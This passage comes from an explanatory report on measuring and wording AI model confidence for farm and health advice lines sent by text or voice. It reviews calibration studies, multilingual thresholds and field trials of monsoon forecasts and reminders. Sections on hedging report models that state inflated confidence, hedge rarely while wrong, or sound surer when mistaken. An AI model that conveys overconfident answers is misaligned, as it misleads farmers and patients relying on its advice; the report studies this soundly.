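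The service rarely has a record of how accurate past diagnoses were, so it usually has to get a confidence figure from the model itself and then express it in text or speech that a farmer will interpret correctly.

### Getting a figure out of the model

A language model writes in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word, and gives every possible next token a probability. When a question has fixed options, software can read the confidence directly. A model that puts 0.7 on "armyworm" and 0.3 on "stem borer" is 70% confident. Free text is harder, because a model that splits its probability between "armyworm" and "fall armyworm" looks less sure than it is. One way round this is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and read the probability of "true". Either way, the service needs access to the probabilities, and companies that sell the use of their models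 typically hide them, as Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*

A service without that access can still ask the model the same question 10 or 20 times and count how many answers agree, but this multiplies the cost of each question and makes callers on a voice line wait. Repeating the question also can't catch a mistake that the model makes every time. A model that has learned the wrong waiting period for a pesticide may give the same wrong number of days in all 20 answers.

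The simplest method is to ask the model to give a number for its confidence along with its answer. This works with any model, but the numbers tend to be too high. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) cites a 2023 study in which models' stated confidence averaged 94%, regardless of how good their explanations were.

### How far off the figures are

Researchers judge these methods by two measures. The first, calibration error, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so a model that assigns 90% confidence to a batch of answers and gets 60% of them right is off by 30 points. The second is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, measured by how often a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A result of 50% is no better than chance. Separation matters more for a service with a cut-off, because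 the service can raise the cut-off if a model is always 30 points too confident, but no cut-off helps when wrong answers score as high as right ones.

Tao and colleagues compared the methods on three sets of factual questions. They scored wording with software trained on people's ratings of how sure different hedges sounded. The table gives the calibration error in percentage points for GPT-5 mini, a small model from 2025. The model correctly answers only about 20% of the SimpleQA questions but nearly 60% of those in NQ-Open.

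| Source of the confidence figure | SimpleQA | NQ-Open | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of an ordinary answer | 48 | 25 | 29 |
| Wording when told to hedge if unsure | 34 | 21 | 23 |
| Figure stated by the model | 29 | 32 | 33 |
| Agreement among repeated answers | 26 | 13 | 11 |

Repeated answers worked best for this model, but the results differed for larger models. Telling Claude Sonnet 4 to hedge when unsure cut its error on SimpleQA from 54 points to 20, and its wording then separated right from wrong answers 82% of the time. The same instruction hardly changed GPT-5. Its error stayed at 47 points, and its wording separated right from wrong answers 53% of the time. Asking for a confidence figure worked better for GPT-5 (72%) but was useless for Claude Sonnet 4 (49%). A service that switches to a new model may therefore also have to change how it measures confidence.

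Confidence is much more accurate when developers train a model specifically to report it and give it a fixed list of options. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 such "decision models" in November 2026. On English questions, the models' confidence was on average 0.4 points above their accuracy, though individual models ranged from 6.4 points too low to 5.7 too high. The questions were also easier, since the models got around 90% right. A model like this could identify a pest from a short list or decide whether a message is urgent, but something else would have to write the advice.

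How well a model judges its own answers to general knowledge questions is a poor guide to how well it will judge its advice on maize. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) cites earlier research which found that models can recognise the limits of their knowledge to some extent, but that this ability doesn't carry over reliably from one kind of task to another. Saketos and colleagues found that even unanimous answers from small models to medical exam questions were often wrong. A farm or health line would have to measure confidence on its own callers' questions, with an agronomist or nurse marking the answers.

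### An English cut-off in Tamil

A cut-off that works in English lets through more errors in other languages. Du, Nguyen and colleagues gave their 25 models matching questions in 14 languages. For each model, they chose the cut-off at which 95% of the English answers it let through were right, then applied it to the other languages. Accuracy among the answers let through dropped to 91.3% in Hindi, 90.6% in Swahili and 90.0% in Tamil.

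The models became less confident outside English, but their confidence fell less than their accuracy. In Tamil, accuracy was 7.8 points lower than in English and confidence was 5.0 points lower. In Swahili, the drops were 7.3 and 3.9 points.

For a line that gets 1,000 questions a day, the average results would work out like this:

| | English | Tamil, English cut-off | Tamil, new cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
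| Answered by the assistant | 850 | 800 | 600 |
| Of these, wrong | 43 | 80 | 30 |
| Passed to staff | 150 | 200 | 400 |

Resetting the cut-off fixes the errors but leaves staff with more than twice as much work as in English. Finding the new cut-off requires marking a sample of answers in each language. Across all the languages, marking 50 answers brought accuracy back to 93.7% and marking 200 brought it to 94.7%, while marking 500 added almost nothing more. One agronomist can mark 200 answers in a few days.

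The choice of model matters more in some languages than in others. All eight models built on Qwen3.8, a Chinese open model, lost between 13.6 and 17.8 points of accuracy in Tamil, while the other 17 lost between 2.9 and 5.7. In German, the two groups differed little. A ministry that picks its model from an English ranking could therefore choose badly for Tamil Nadu.

These results may still be too favourable. A language model had translated about a fifth of the non-English questions, and the tested models did better on such translations than on human ones in all 23 comparisons. On a Tamil reading test, accuracy was 15.3 points lower than in English with the human translation, but only 6.2 points lower with the machine translation. The village Tamil that a farmer speaks into a phone is probably further from English than either translation.

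Earlier work suggests why confidence doesn't fall far enough. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, studied more than 100 languages and found that the average calibration error of Llama 3, a 2024 model, was 4.6% in English and 23.1% in other languages. A model processes text in a series of layers. The last layer, shaped by training mostly in English, gave a worse signal of confidence than the layers shortly before it. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) points to a later stage of training, in which developers use examples in widely used languages to teach a model to follow instructions. This stage made models more confident in languages with little training data, but hardly more accurate.

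If a service translates every question into English so that it can use the English cut-off, the score covers only the answer to the translated question. ASHABot's software transcribed a mention of a newborn's slow breathing as "slow mother-in-law", and a model could have been fully confident in its answer to that mistaken question.

### From a figure to a word

An assistant with a good estimate of a probability still has to put it into words. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues tested nine models on this in July 2026. They gave each model a list of 100 simulated estimates of the chance of an event, such as a flood or an allergic reaction. The model picked one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". It also picked a phrase for how firm the estimate was, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain". A score of 1 meant that higher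 chances always got stronger phrases and that the model used the whole range.

GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood and always gave the same phrase for the same numbers. Two Qwen3 models came next with 0.78 and 0.70, and the others, mostly small and cheap to run, did worse. So a strong model can put a forecaster's chance of rain into words consistently, at least in English, the only language tested.

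No model scored above 0.40 for conveying how firm the estimate was, and GPT-5.4 scored only 0.37. Nearly all of them used phrases such as "somewhat certain", whatever the numbers were. Giving them the key figures instead of the raw list didn't help, so the difficulty seems to be choosing the words.

The test was probably too harsh on this point. Even the least firm estimates typically varied by no more than about 7 percentage points either way, so a model could reasonably never give the answer "completely uncertain". When the researchers used a different measure of spread, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57.

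Those models were describing someone else's numbers. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) examines how models describe confidence in their own answers. It allows that a model may use hedges differently from people. If a particular model always used "perhaps" for 80% confidence, a service could learn that and translate it.

Researchers tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions in May 2026. For each hedge, they calculated a model's average confidence in the sentences where it used that hedge. They judged confidence by whether the model's repeated answers contradicted the sentence. For GPT-5, an average taken from one set of questions differed from its confidence on new questions from the same set by 11 points, and on other sets by 26 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro had smaller gaps of 8 and 12 points, but its hedges all stood for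 much the same level of confidence.

Most of the apparent order in models' hedges, from doubtful to sure, came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as one of the hedges. With it included, one Qwen3 model's rankings on different sets of questions had a correlation of 0.88, where 1 means the same order every time. Without it, the correlation fell to 0.27. For Gemini 2.5 Flash it fell from 0.86 to 0.39, though one small model showed no drop.

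This loss matters less in a short message than in a long report, because a 70-character text has little room for more than "sure" or "not sure". A service can also treat any hedge as a reason to add a check or pass the question on.

Models may also hedge too rarely. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) traced their confident wording to the stage of training in which people rate answers, because raters were biased against text that expressed uncertainty. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) describe a test in which ChatGPT gave wrong details about news articles 67% of the time but hedged in only 7.5% of its replies. Ulmer and colleagues also tested five commercial models. Some used confident and doubtful words in line with their accuracy, while others sounded more confident when they were wrong.

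The reader may also take a probability word to mean a different number from the one the model started with. Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4's estimates matched people's for some probability words but not others, and that the match was worse in Chinese contexts. Wilkinson (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, quotes Kejriwal's example that a model may use "likely" for 80% while a reader takes it to mean about 65%.

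Such words mean different things to different people, and their meaning also changes with the stakes. In research that Ulmer and colleagues review, people took "possible" to mean a higher chance of deafness than of insomnia, although both were equally common. So "possibly malaria" may sound more likely to a mother than "possibly a cold", even if the assistant gives both the same odds.

### What people do with a hedge

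Most of the experiments on how people respond to uncertainty expressed in a chatbot's answers used paid online participants in the United States, who read on-screen answers much longer than a text message.

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most saw answers from an imaginary AI search engine, adapted from real replies by Microsoft's Copilot. Half the answers were right. In two of the groups, the researchers randomly chose half the answers to open with a hedge, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than the others.

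| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 81% | 64% |
| Some with "I'm not sure, but…" | 75% | 73% |
| Some with "It's not clear, but…" | 78% | 68% |
| No AI answers | 58% | 74% |

The first-person hedge significantly reduced agreement and improved accuracy, but it also made people less willing to use the system (2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 without hedges). The impersonal hedge had weaker effects on agreement and accuracy, which could be due to chance, and did not make people less willing to use the system.

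Random hedges helped because this AI was wrong so often that almost any reason to doubt it was useful. If an assistant is right 90% of the time, random hedges will mostly make people doubt correct answers. To help in that case, hedges have to be attached to the doubtful answers, which again requires measuring confidence.

The participants could also look things up. Among those shown first-person hedges, 23% said they searched the internet when the answer had no hedge, and 34% when it had one. The group that got no AI answers was the most accurate, and 93% of them searched. A farmer with a basic phone can't search the internet, so "not sure" helps her only if the message also gives her something to check.

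*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of a model's confidence reaches the reader. In the study, 301 native English speakers in the United States estimated how likely answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini were to be right, using only the models' explanations. They generally overrated the models' accuracy. The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones 75–78% of the time, but the participants' estimates did so only 59–60% of the time.

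Longer explanations made people more confident in an answer without helping them tell whether it was right. The long explanations were typically 64 to 115 words, the short ones 24 to 34, and the briefest, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]", about nine. People trusted the nine-word version least, but were no worse at judging whether the answer was right than with the long one. Text messages are too short to gain trust through length.

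Steyvers and colleagues then selected, from judgements they had already collected, those in which the wording ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") matched the model's internal confidence. In this selection, people's estimates were closer to the truth, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The result still needs a direct test because the matching was done after the judgements were collected. But the method would suit a helpline. Software could add "Not sure:" to any answer with a low confidence score, which takes only nine characters and doesn't rely on the model's own hedging.

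Showing people more detail about an AI's uncertainty can backfire. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested three ways of displaying a model's uncertainty with 192 Americans who all had university degrees. None of them made people's answers to medical questions more accurate. Highlighting uncertain words in red raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%, and a diagram showing the uncertainty of each reasoning step led people to check other sources less often. The third display, a single confidence score for the whole answer, is the only one that would fit in an SMS, and it didn't help even these graduates, who also had links and a search box. The uncertainty estimates came from GPT-4o mini, and the researchers suggest that overconfident estimates may be one reason the displays didn't help.

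The experiment with AI answers closest in length to a text message is in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025). To compare languages, the researchers recruited 45 bilingual speakers each of English and French, English and German, and English and Japanese. Participants saw a hard geography question and only the opening of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's…", then chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up.

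Participants relied on confident openings 66% of the time in English and 79% in Japanese. On a separate set of exam questions, GPT-4o was wrong in 11% of its confident English answers and 15% of its confident Japanese ones. Multiplying the two rates gives the chance that someone relies on a confident answer that is wrong, about 7% in English and 12% in Japanese.

GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese, as Japanese speakers do, but the extra hedging didn't protect users. Japanese speakers were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English, probably because they are used to hearing hedges where there is little doubt. An assistant that learned to hedge from English could therefore give too weak a warning in a language where "I think" is ordinary politeness. Rathi and colleagues tested no Indian or African languages, so a service in Telugu or Hausa would have to find out which words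 its callers take seriously.

People tend to rely on plain statements even more than on emphatic ones. Shortening "I think it's armyworm" to "armyworm" therefore leaves the farmer with the wording she is probably most inclined to believe, not a neutral message.

### Doubt in a synthetic voice

Unsure people usually sound unsure. According to *Audio-Text Cross-Attention with Psycholinguistic Support Features for Ambivalence/Hesitancy Recognition* (2026), doubtful speakers take longer to start, pause more, speak more slowly and let their pitch rise at the end. Listeners use many of these cues to judge certainty, though not always correctly. In *Recognizing Uncertainty in Speech*, Pon-Barry and Shieber (2011) asked speakers how certain they were and listeners how certain the speakers sounded, and the answers often differed.

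The cues also work in synthetic speech. *Fillers in Spoken Language Understanding* (2023) describes a 2013 experiment in which delays combined with fillers such as "um" made a synthetic voice's answers seem less certain. In another experiment, from 2022, speech without fillers sounded more confident, and speech with a filler in the middle of a sentence sounded the least confident. An ordinary synthetic voice speaks fluently, so it will tend to sound sure even when its answers are wrong.

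Designers could add hesitation to doubtful answers, but phone calls already have delays. If a reply takes four seconds because the network is slow or the service is comparing 20 drafts, the answer may sound uncertain even when the model's confidence is high. Deliberate pauses also use up call time that the service may need for the rule about harvesting.

Stokes, Sanker and colleagues (2024), in *Voicing Uncertainty*, tested whether hearing a forecast instead of reading it changes what people decide. They had 218 people in the United States play a version of the road-salting game, in which salting cost $1,000 and leaving an icy road unsalted cost $3,000. Some read the forecast as a paragraph, and others heard the same words in one of six synthetic voices. The voices slowed to 65% of normal speed for hedges such as "could potentially" and to 70% for numbers, with slightly lower pitch for both.

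The spoken forecasts led to riskier decisions. But every voice slowed down for the hedges, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the slowing conveyed any doubt. The lower pitch may even have made the voices sound more confident, since *From Delays to Densities* (2024) cites several studies in which listeners heard a lower pitch as a sign of confidence. Until someone tests hesitation on a real phone line, it is safer for an assistant to express doubt in words.

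Differences between the six American voices had little effect on decisions or trust. In a smaller exploratory comparison, Stokes and colleagues found that listeners gave lower trust ratings to forecasts in Indian and Kenyan accents than to those in British and American accents. But all the listeners were in the United States, and a caller in Kenya may well prefer a local accent.

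## What people did when advice came by phone

In most of the experiments on hedges, percentages and voices, people answered questions about imagined decisions. A farmer who gets a real forecast also has seed to buy and perhaps a loan to repay, so she may understand the message and still ignore it. Field trials measure how much land farmers plant and what they spend, or whether patients finish their tablets.

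These trials are fairly good evidence that a short message can change what people do. Nearly all of them compare a message with no message, so they are much weaker evidence on whether a message should state a probability or give an instruction.

### One forecast, opposite responses

In 2022, Burlig, Jina and colleagues gave farmers in Telangana a forecast of the monsoon's arrival about 40 days ahead. They randomly assigned 100 villages to get the forecast, 50 to get an offer of weather insurance and 100 to get neither (*Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation*, 2024). The three groups had 497, 248 and 495 households respectively, according to J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India*.

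Researchers asked each farmer when they expected the monsoon, then delivered the forecast in early May, though not by phone. According to J-PAL, the message said that the monsoon "is likely to start over Telangana between June 11th and June 19th", with a dry spell likely until 29 June and continuous rain after that.

That wording contains no percentage. The model, from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research in Germany, gives a probability for each possible date, and EPIC India's *India’s farmers could use better monsoon forecasts* explains that a date range can summarise these probabilities. J-PAL reports that the forecast was accurate in each of the previous ten years, but when the researchers tested it on old data, it was accurate in only about 73% of the past fifty. A method that is right 73% of the time has about a 4% chance of being right ten years in a row, so the forecast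 has either improved or been lucky. The wording could have included the long-term accuracy rate by adding "Right 7 years in 10", which is 19 characters.

An early monsoon means a longer growing season, so the forecast was bad news for farmers who had expected rain sooner and good news for those who had expected it later. The table compares each group with farmers with similar expectations in the villages that received no forecast.

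| | Expected rain earlier | Expected about the forecast date | Expected rain later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land planted | −22% | No clear change | +21% |
| Farm profit | −$400 | No clear change | −$65 |
| Farm profit, unflooded farms only | −$341 | −$96 | +$498 |
| Household welfare, in standard deviations | +0.14 | 0.00 | +0.05 |

If the three groups were equally large, the average change in land planted would be close to zero. Researchers who hadn't asked about expectations could easily have concluded that farmers ignored the forecast.

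The farmers responded in opposite ways because they held different beliefs about when the same monsoon would arrive. A farmer who expects rain on 1 June and one who expects it on 28 June should make more similar plans once both believe the forecast. An instruction to plan for an average season might have moved them in the same two directions. The trial shows that farmers can use a forecast without being told what to do, but it can't show that an instruction would have worked less well.

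The profit figures are also hard to interpret. The forecast got the monsoon's timing right, but heavy floods hit Telangana in early July. Farmers who had received good news had planted more valuable crops, and they reported about $200 more in crop damage than similar farmers without the forecast. Their profit figure of −$65 is also very imprecise, with a standard error of $345.

The farmers who received bad news earned less from farming, yet their welfare, measured by combining consumption, assets and savings, improved the most. They had put less money into a season they expected to be short, and some seem to have turned to other business, though that estimate is imprecise. Across all forecast villages, food consumption per person rose by 7%. The insurance also led farmers to invest more, but it produced no measurable gain in welfare.

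*How AI Weather Forecasts Are Transforming Farming In Telangana* (Kulkarni, 2026) reports a World Bank claim that AI forecasts saved small farmers in the state up to $560. That figure applies only to the farmers who saved the most, and even the best-placed group in this trial gained less than that on average.

### Counting decisions instead of rupees

Suppose a flood alert gives an 80% chance that the river will flood. Moving the grain store costs a household 500 rupees and saves 5,000 if the flood comes. Acting on the alert is worth 3,500 rupees on average (0.8 × 5,000 − 500). But a trial in a single season would find a gain of 4,500 rupees per household if the river floods, or a loss of 500 if it doesn't. Adding a million more households wouldn't bring the result closer to the average, because they all live beside the same river.

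Aitken and colleagues use a similar example to argue that a trial in one season generally can't measure a forecast's value, and that researchers would have to repeat it over many years and places. Partly for this reason, Aitken's team prefers to count how many farmers change a decision. In their model, farmers switch only when the forecast changes the odds enough to make another choice better for them, and those who would do the same thing whatever the forecast gain nothing from it. So at least as many farmers benefit as would be expected to change a decision in any one season.

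Decisions are also easier to measure than outcomes. A farmer's harvest depends on pests and floods as well as on when she sowed, so detecting a forecast's effect on the harvest takes a much larger survey than detecting its effect on the sowing date.

The argument depends on the forecast being calibrated and including what farmers already know about the weather. It also depends on farmers understanding the forecast and choosing what is best for themselves. If these conditions don't hold, counting decisions can favor the wrong message.

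In the earlier example, farmer A waits and farmer B plants when they have no forecast. In a season with a 30% chance of seed failure, those are also their best choices, so telling them the chance changes neither decision. If the ministry sends "wait" instead, B changes his plan and loses 800 rupees on average. The instruction changes half the farmers' decisions and the percentage changes none, but every farmer who changes his plan is worse off.

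A misunderstanding counts as a success in the same way, for instance if A misreads the 30% and plants instead of waiting.

Burlig and colleagues had a partial safeguard because they had recorded farmers' beliefs beforehand. After the forecast, beliefs in the forecast villages were 26% closer to the predicted date than in the comparison villages. Farmers who had expected an earlier date and those who had expected a later one both adjusted their planting in the expected direction. Misreading alone is unlikely to produce that pattern. Researchers can't make the same check with a survey that asks only "Did you change your plans?"

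### Nine million text messages

India's agriculture ministry used the Potsdam forecast again in 2024, this time by SMS. The message went to 850,000 farmers in Telangana and, according to PxD's *Scaling farmers’ access to accurate, timely, and relevant weather forecasts*, gave a nine-day range for the start of the monsoon. Another 8.6 million messages, sent across five states, forecast total rainfall from June to September.

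The ministry and PxD usually give the total as 9.45 million farmers. But PxD notes that 400,000 of the Telangana farmers received both forecasts, so about 9.05 million different people received forecasts.

Before the launch, farmers in focus groups and phone surveys asked for precise dates, information on the accuracy of past forecasts, and short messages. PxD's *Scaling Insights* (2025) lists all three but does not discuss how to fit them into one text. A precise date takes little space, but it implies more certainty than a forecaster can have 40 days ahead.

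The pilot was well designed to measure effects. In some randomly chosen sub-districts of Telangana, 30% of farmers got the monsoon forecast, and in others 90% did, which would help show whether farmers passed it on to neighbours. For the rainfall forecast, 1,000 to 2,000 farmers in each district got no message. Survey teams planned to reach 23,000 farmers by phone after sowing and visit about 2,500 around harvest.

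PxD's registry entry gives no results from those comparisons. The published figures come from a survey of 339 farmers after the messages had gone out. In that survey, 39% said they had used the forecast to decide when to plant, and 30% said they had used it to decide which crops to grow. The survey had no comparison group, so it can't show how many would have made the same choices without the forecast.

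### From five probabilities to one text

In 2025 the ministry switched to the AI blend that Aitken and colleagues had built, and sent weekly texts to about 38 million farmers in 13 states. The texts were in Hindi, Punjabi, Marathi, Odia and Bangla. PxD (2025) says it tested several rounds of wording with farmers beforehand.

To turn the model's five probabilities for each map square into a text, the forecasting team picked the two consecutive weeks with the highest combined probability, or a single week if its chance was above 65%. Here are two invented forecasts:

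| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Later | Period chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square X | 20% | 28% | 17% | 15% | 20% | Weeks 1–2 (48%) |
| Square Y | 40% | 50% | 6% | 3% | 1% | Weeks 1–2 (90%) |

The rule picks the same fortnight for both squares, although in X the monsoon is more likely than not to miss it. If a text gives the dates without the percentage, farmers in X and Y read the same words. In their theory, Aitken and colleagues warn against this kind of "coarsening", which removes information that some farmers could use. They describe the 2025 forecasts as probabilistic, but the important question for a farmer in X is whether the message included the 48%.

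A local forecast was useful that season because the monsoon reached Kerala early, and anyone who judged by that would have expected rain too soon. The University of Chicago Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth describes Parasnath Tiwari, a farmer in Madhya Pradesh, who switched to more lucrative crops because the message convinced him that the season would be long enough. He passed the forecast on to other farmers and now plans to rely on such forecasts.

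Some messages came too late. In seven of the 28 squares that received forecasts, lasting rains, as the researchers defined them, had begun before the first text went out. The ministry kept sending messages for a square until the weather service declared that the monsoon had reached at least half of it, which could happen after the rains that mattered to farmers had begun.

The programme cost about $0.027 per farmer according to the Innovation Commission, or roughly $1 million in total. The economist Michael Kremer, who co-founded PxD and worked on the forecasts, estimates that it probably generated more than $100 for farmers per dollar spent. That would require an average gain of only $2.70 per farmer. If one farmer in ten changed a decision and gained $27, the estimate would hold even if the other nine ignored the text. Almost any wording could achieve that return, so the estimate doesn't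 help anyone choose between wordings.

### Did 31–52% of farmers change their plans?

PIB, the Indian government's press office, reports that 31–52% of surveyed farmers adjusted their sowing and land preparation because of the 2025 forecasts. These figures probably come from phone surveys in states where the ministry had sent the texts. PxD's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India* describes samples of 4,050 farmers in Bihar and 7,275 in Madhya Pradesh, all from areas that received the forecasts. The government's own farm call centres conducted the interviews.

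Those surveys had no comparison group. Farmers adjust their sowing to the weather every year, and one who delayed because her field was dry might credit the text when an official call centre asks about it. The percentage also depends on who counts as "surveyed". If, hypothetically, only 40% of recipients remembered the text and interviewers asked only them, 31–52% of those asked would be 12–21% of all recipients.

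In an older trial, published in 2012, Marcel Fafchamps and Bart Minten tested a commercial SMS service in 100 villages in Maharashtra. The service sent crop prices, weather forecasts and farming advice. Farmers who received it linked a number of their decisions to it, but they were not significantly more likely than farmers who hadn't been offered it to change crop varieties or farming practices, and they lost about as much to rainstorms.

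Innovation Commission suggests that the weather forecasts may not have stood out, since farmers received up to a hundred messages a month, or more than three a day. A safety warning would have the same trouble getting noticed among that many texts. The trial also predates current forecasts by more than a decade, so it is weak evidence of how useful a good forecast would be today.

### Do calls add anything to a text?

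Odisha provides a better comparison for 2025. The state government sent the monsoon forecast as a recorded call in 57 randomly chosen blocks (administrative areas smaller than a district). Farmers there also got the ministry's SMS, while farmers in 61 other blocks got only the SMS. PxD surveyed 1,007 farmers in the blocks that got both and 1,051 in the SMS-only blocks.

*Experimental study of Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination (Round 1)* (Harigaya, 2025) lists planting dates, crop choice and crop damage among its main outcomes. The survey also tests whether farmers understood the probabilities, which very few field trials do. The team registered these plans in October, two months after the first survey round began, so the registration gives less protection than usual against choosing outcomes after some answers have been collected.

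PxD now lists the experiment as completed but gives no results. The AEA RCT Registry (2026), where economists record their trials, shows that the team moved the end date from December 2025 to June 2026.

Even when the results appear, a small effect could be hard to detect, because farmers in the same block get the same weather and tend to act alike. Assuming a modest correlation of 0.05 within blocks, a sample of this size can reliably detect a difference of about 8 percentage points. Farmers on the state's earlier advice service answered 55% of their calls. At that rate, the calls would have to change the behaviour of about 15 in every 100 farmers who picked up for the study to reliably detect an effect.

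The trial also can't measure the effect of the forecast itself, because both groups received it by text. It can show whether hearing the forecast as well as reading it makes a difference, which is useful for a state deciding whether to pay for calls.

### A late monsoon in 2026

The India Meteorological Department (IMD), the national weather service, launched its own AI-based forecast in May 2026. It gives the chances of the monsoon's arrival up to four weeks ahead and is updated every Wednesday (Mukherjee, 2026, *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model*). It covers 3,196 blocks in 15 states and one union territory, so a farmer gets a forecast for her own block instead of a square more than 200 kilometres wide. The agriculture ministry's data systems pass the forecasts on to services that reach farmers. In Telangana, these services use WhatsApp.

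On 15 May, IMD forecast that the monsoon would reach Kerala by 26 May, according to *When the rains miss ‘Ashar’* (Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth, 2026). It arrived on 4 June, and S&P Global reports that rainfall up to 15 June was 32% below normal across the country and 49% below normal in central India.

The forecast date for Kerala is separate from the forecasts for each block, so the delay doesn't show that the new model failed. But farmers often treat news of the monsoon's arrival in the south as a signal for their own fields. Researchers could use the year to find out whether farmers who had local odds waited to sow while others sowed too early. Evidence Action names Development Innovation Lab-India as the research and evaluation partner for the Telangana service.

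### When to spray and when to move the grain

Forecasts for the next few days lead to simpler decisions than forecasts for a season. Innovation Commission counts six rigorous randomised trials of weather forecasts, five of which found that farmers changed what they did.

- In Pakistan, farmers who received digital forecasts were less likely to irrigate or apply pesticide when heavy rain was on the way.
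- In Ghana, farmers in communities that got forecasts by SMS timed planting, fertiliser and pesticide for days with light rain in the forecast.
- In Benin, SMS forecasts lowered labour costs, by about 23% according to PxD, and raised yields. This was a pilot experiment.
- In Colombia, farmers who got forecasts and crop prices by SMS spent about $103 less on labour, but the estimate is imprecise.

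The Commission's summary doesn't say whether any of these messages gave a probability. The wording may matter less for decisions like spraying, because hardly any farmer gains by spraying just before a downpour, so "heavy rain tomorrow" and "don't spray tomorrow" lead to the same action. The case for giving a probability is stronger for sowing.

In Bihar, flood forecasts issued two to four days ahead led people to prepare more and cut their medical costs by 30%. Local volunteers relayed these warnings, so the result can't be credited to phone messages alone. Unlike Odisha's weekly advice calls, these forecasts gave people time to act before a flood.

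A pest alert for potato farmers in Bangladesh is closer to the armyworm message. It warned farmers when the weather put their crop at risk of disease. Those who received it spent 8% more on fertiliser and harvested 7% more, apparently because they were less likely to lose the crop and so more willing to invest in it.

These trials give mixed evidence on whether farmers pass forecasts on. In Pakistan, farmers without the service discussed the weather more and changed their behaviour when more of their peers received forecasts. Burlig and colleagues looked for sharing within villages in Telangana and found no evidence of it. Where farmers do share forecasts, a trial understates the effect of a message because some of the comparison farmers have heard it too. None of these results shows whether farmers who pass on a forecast also pass on its uncertainty, such as the word "likely".

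### Reminders to patients

Health services have tested text messages for longer than farm services have, mostly as reminders. In a 2013 Cochrane review, 79% of patients kept their appointments after a text reminder, compared with 80% after a phone call and 68% with no reminder. These reminders don't have to convey uncertainty, and they concern something patients have already agreed to do.

A trial in Kenya combined text messages with phone calls from health workers. Richard Lester and colleagues followed 538 patients starting HIV treatment and published the results in 2010. Once a week, the clinic texted half of them "Mambo?", Swahili for "How are you?". Patients replied that they were fine or had a problem, and a health worker phoned anyone who reported a problem or didn't answer within two days. After a year, treatment had suppressed the virus in 57% of the texted patients, compared with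 48% of the others.

The message contained no medical advice, so there was no caveat that could be lost. It served to identify who needed a call, much as an assistant that answers only when sure would. But a later trial of the same approach, with 700 patients in Nairobi, found no improvement in how many people stayed in care. After a year, 79% of those who got the texts were still attending, compared with 81% of those who didn't.

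Messages that try to teach people something new have a more mixed record. Kilkari, an Indian government service, makes recorded calls to pregnant women and new mothers. In a trial with about 5,000 women in Madhya Pradesh, published in 2022, the calls had no significant effect on exclusive breastfeeding, though the use of reversible contraception rose by about 4 percentage points.

There is even less evidence on AI health advice by phone. The PROMPTS trial in Kenya came closest to testing this, but it couldn't separate the effect of the automatic replies from that of the rest of the service. In PATH's trial of a voice line in Nigeria, the callers are health workers, who have more training than most patients and can examine the person they are calling about.

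### Trials that change the message itself

To show which version of a message works better, a trial has to send different versions to similar people. Few trials have done this outside the laboratory. Two of the clearest examples are health trials that compared reminders of different lengths.

Cristian Pop-Eleches and colleagues randomly assigned 431 HIV patients in Kenya to receive short or long texts, daily or weekly, or no texts. They reported in 2011 that 53% of those who got weekly messages took at least 90% of their doses, compared with 40% of those who got none. Daily messages didn't help, and neither did adding words of encouragement. In Ghana, Julia Raifman and colleagues sent reminders to people taking malaria tablets. Without a reminder, 61.5% finished the course. A simple text raised that to roughly 70%, and adding a sentence about why finishing mattered didn't raise it further.

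| Trial | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| HIV reminders in Kenya | Length and frequency of the text | Weekly texts helped, longer ones did no better |
| Malaria reminders in Ghana | An extra sentence of explanation | No added benefit |
| Rain forecasts in Karnataka | Stating the chance as well as the amount | Farmers answered about as many calls |
| Monsoon forecasts in Odisha | Adding a recorded call to the SMS | None posted by PxD |

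The reminder trials suggest that a service can drop encouragement to make room for a safety caveat. They aren't evidence that it can drop the caveat itself, because a patient halfway through a course of tablets already knows what to take, whereas a farmer who has never heard of a waiting period before harvest needs to be told about it.

None of the four trials compared messages that gave a probability with messages that gave only an instruction and measured what people did. That comparison would be cheap to run with monsoon texts. The ministry could randomly assign farmers to receive the dates alone, the dates with a probability, a plain instruction, or a conditional instruction such as "No spare seed? Wait." Interviewers would need to ask farmers beforehand when they expected the rain and how much seed they could spare, then check afterwards what they understood and when they sowed.

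The survey would need about 1,600 farmers per version, or 6,400 in all, to detect a difference of 5 percentage points between any two versions. PxD's 2025 samples in Bihar and Madhya Pradesh totaled more than 11,000.

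## How to train and test an assistant for short messages and calls

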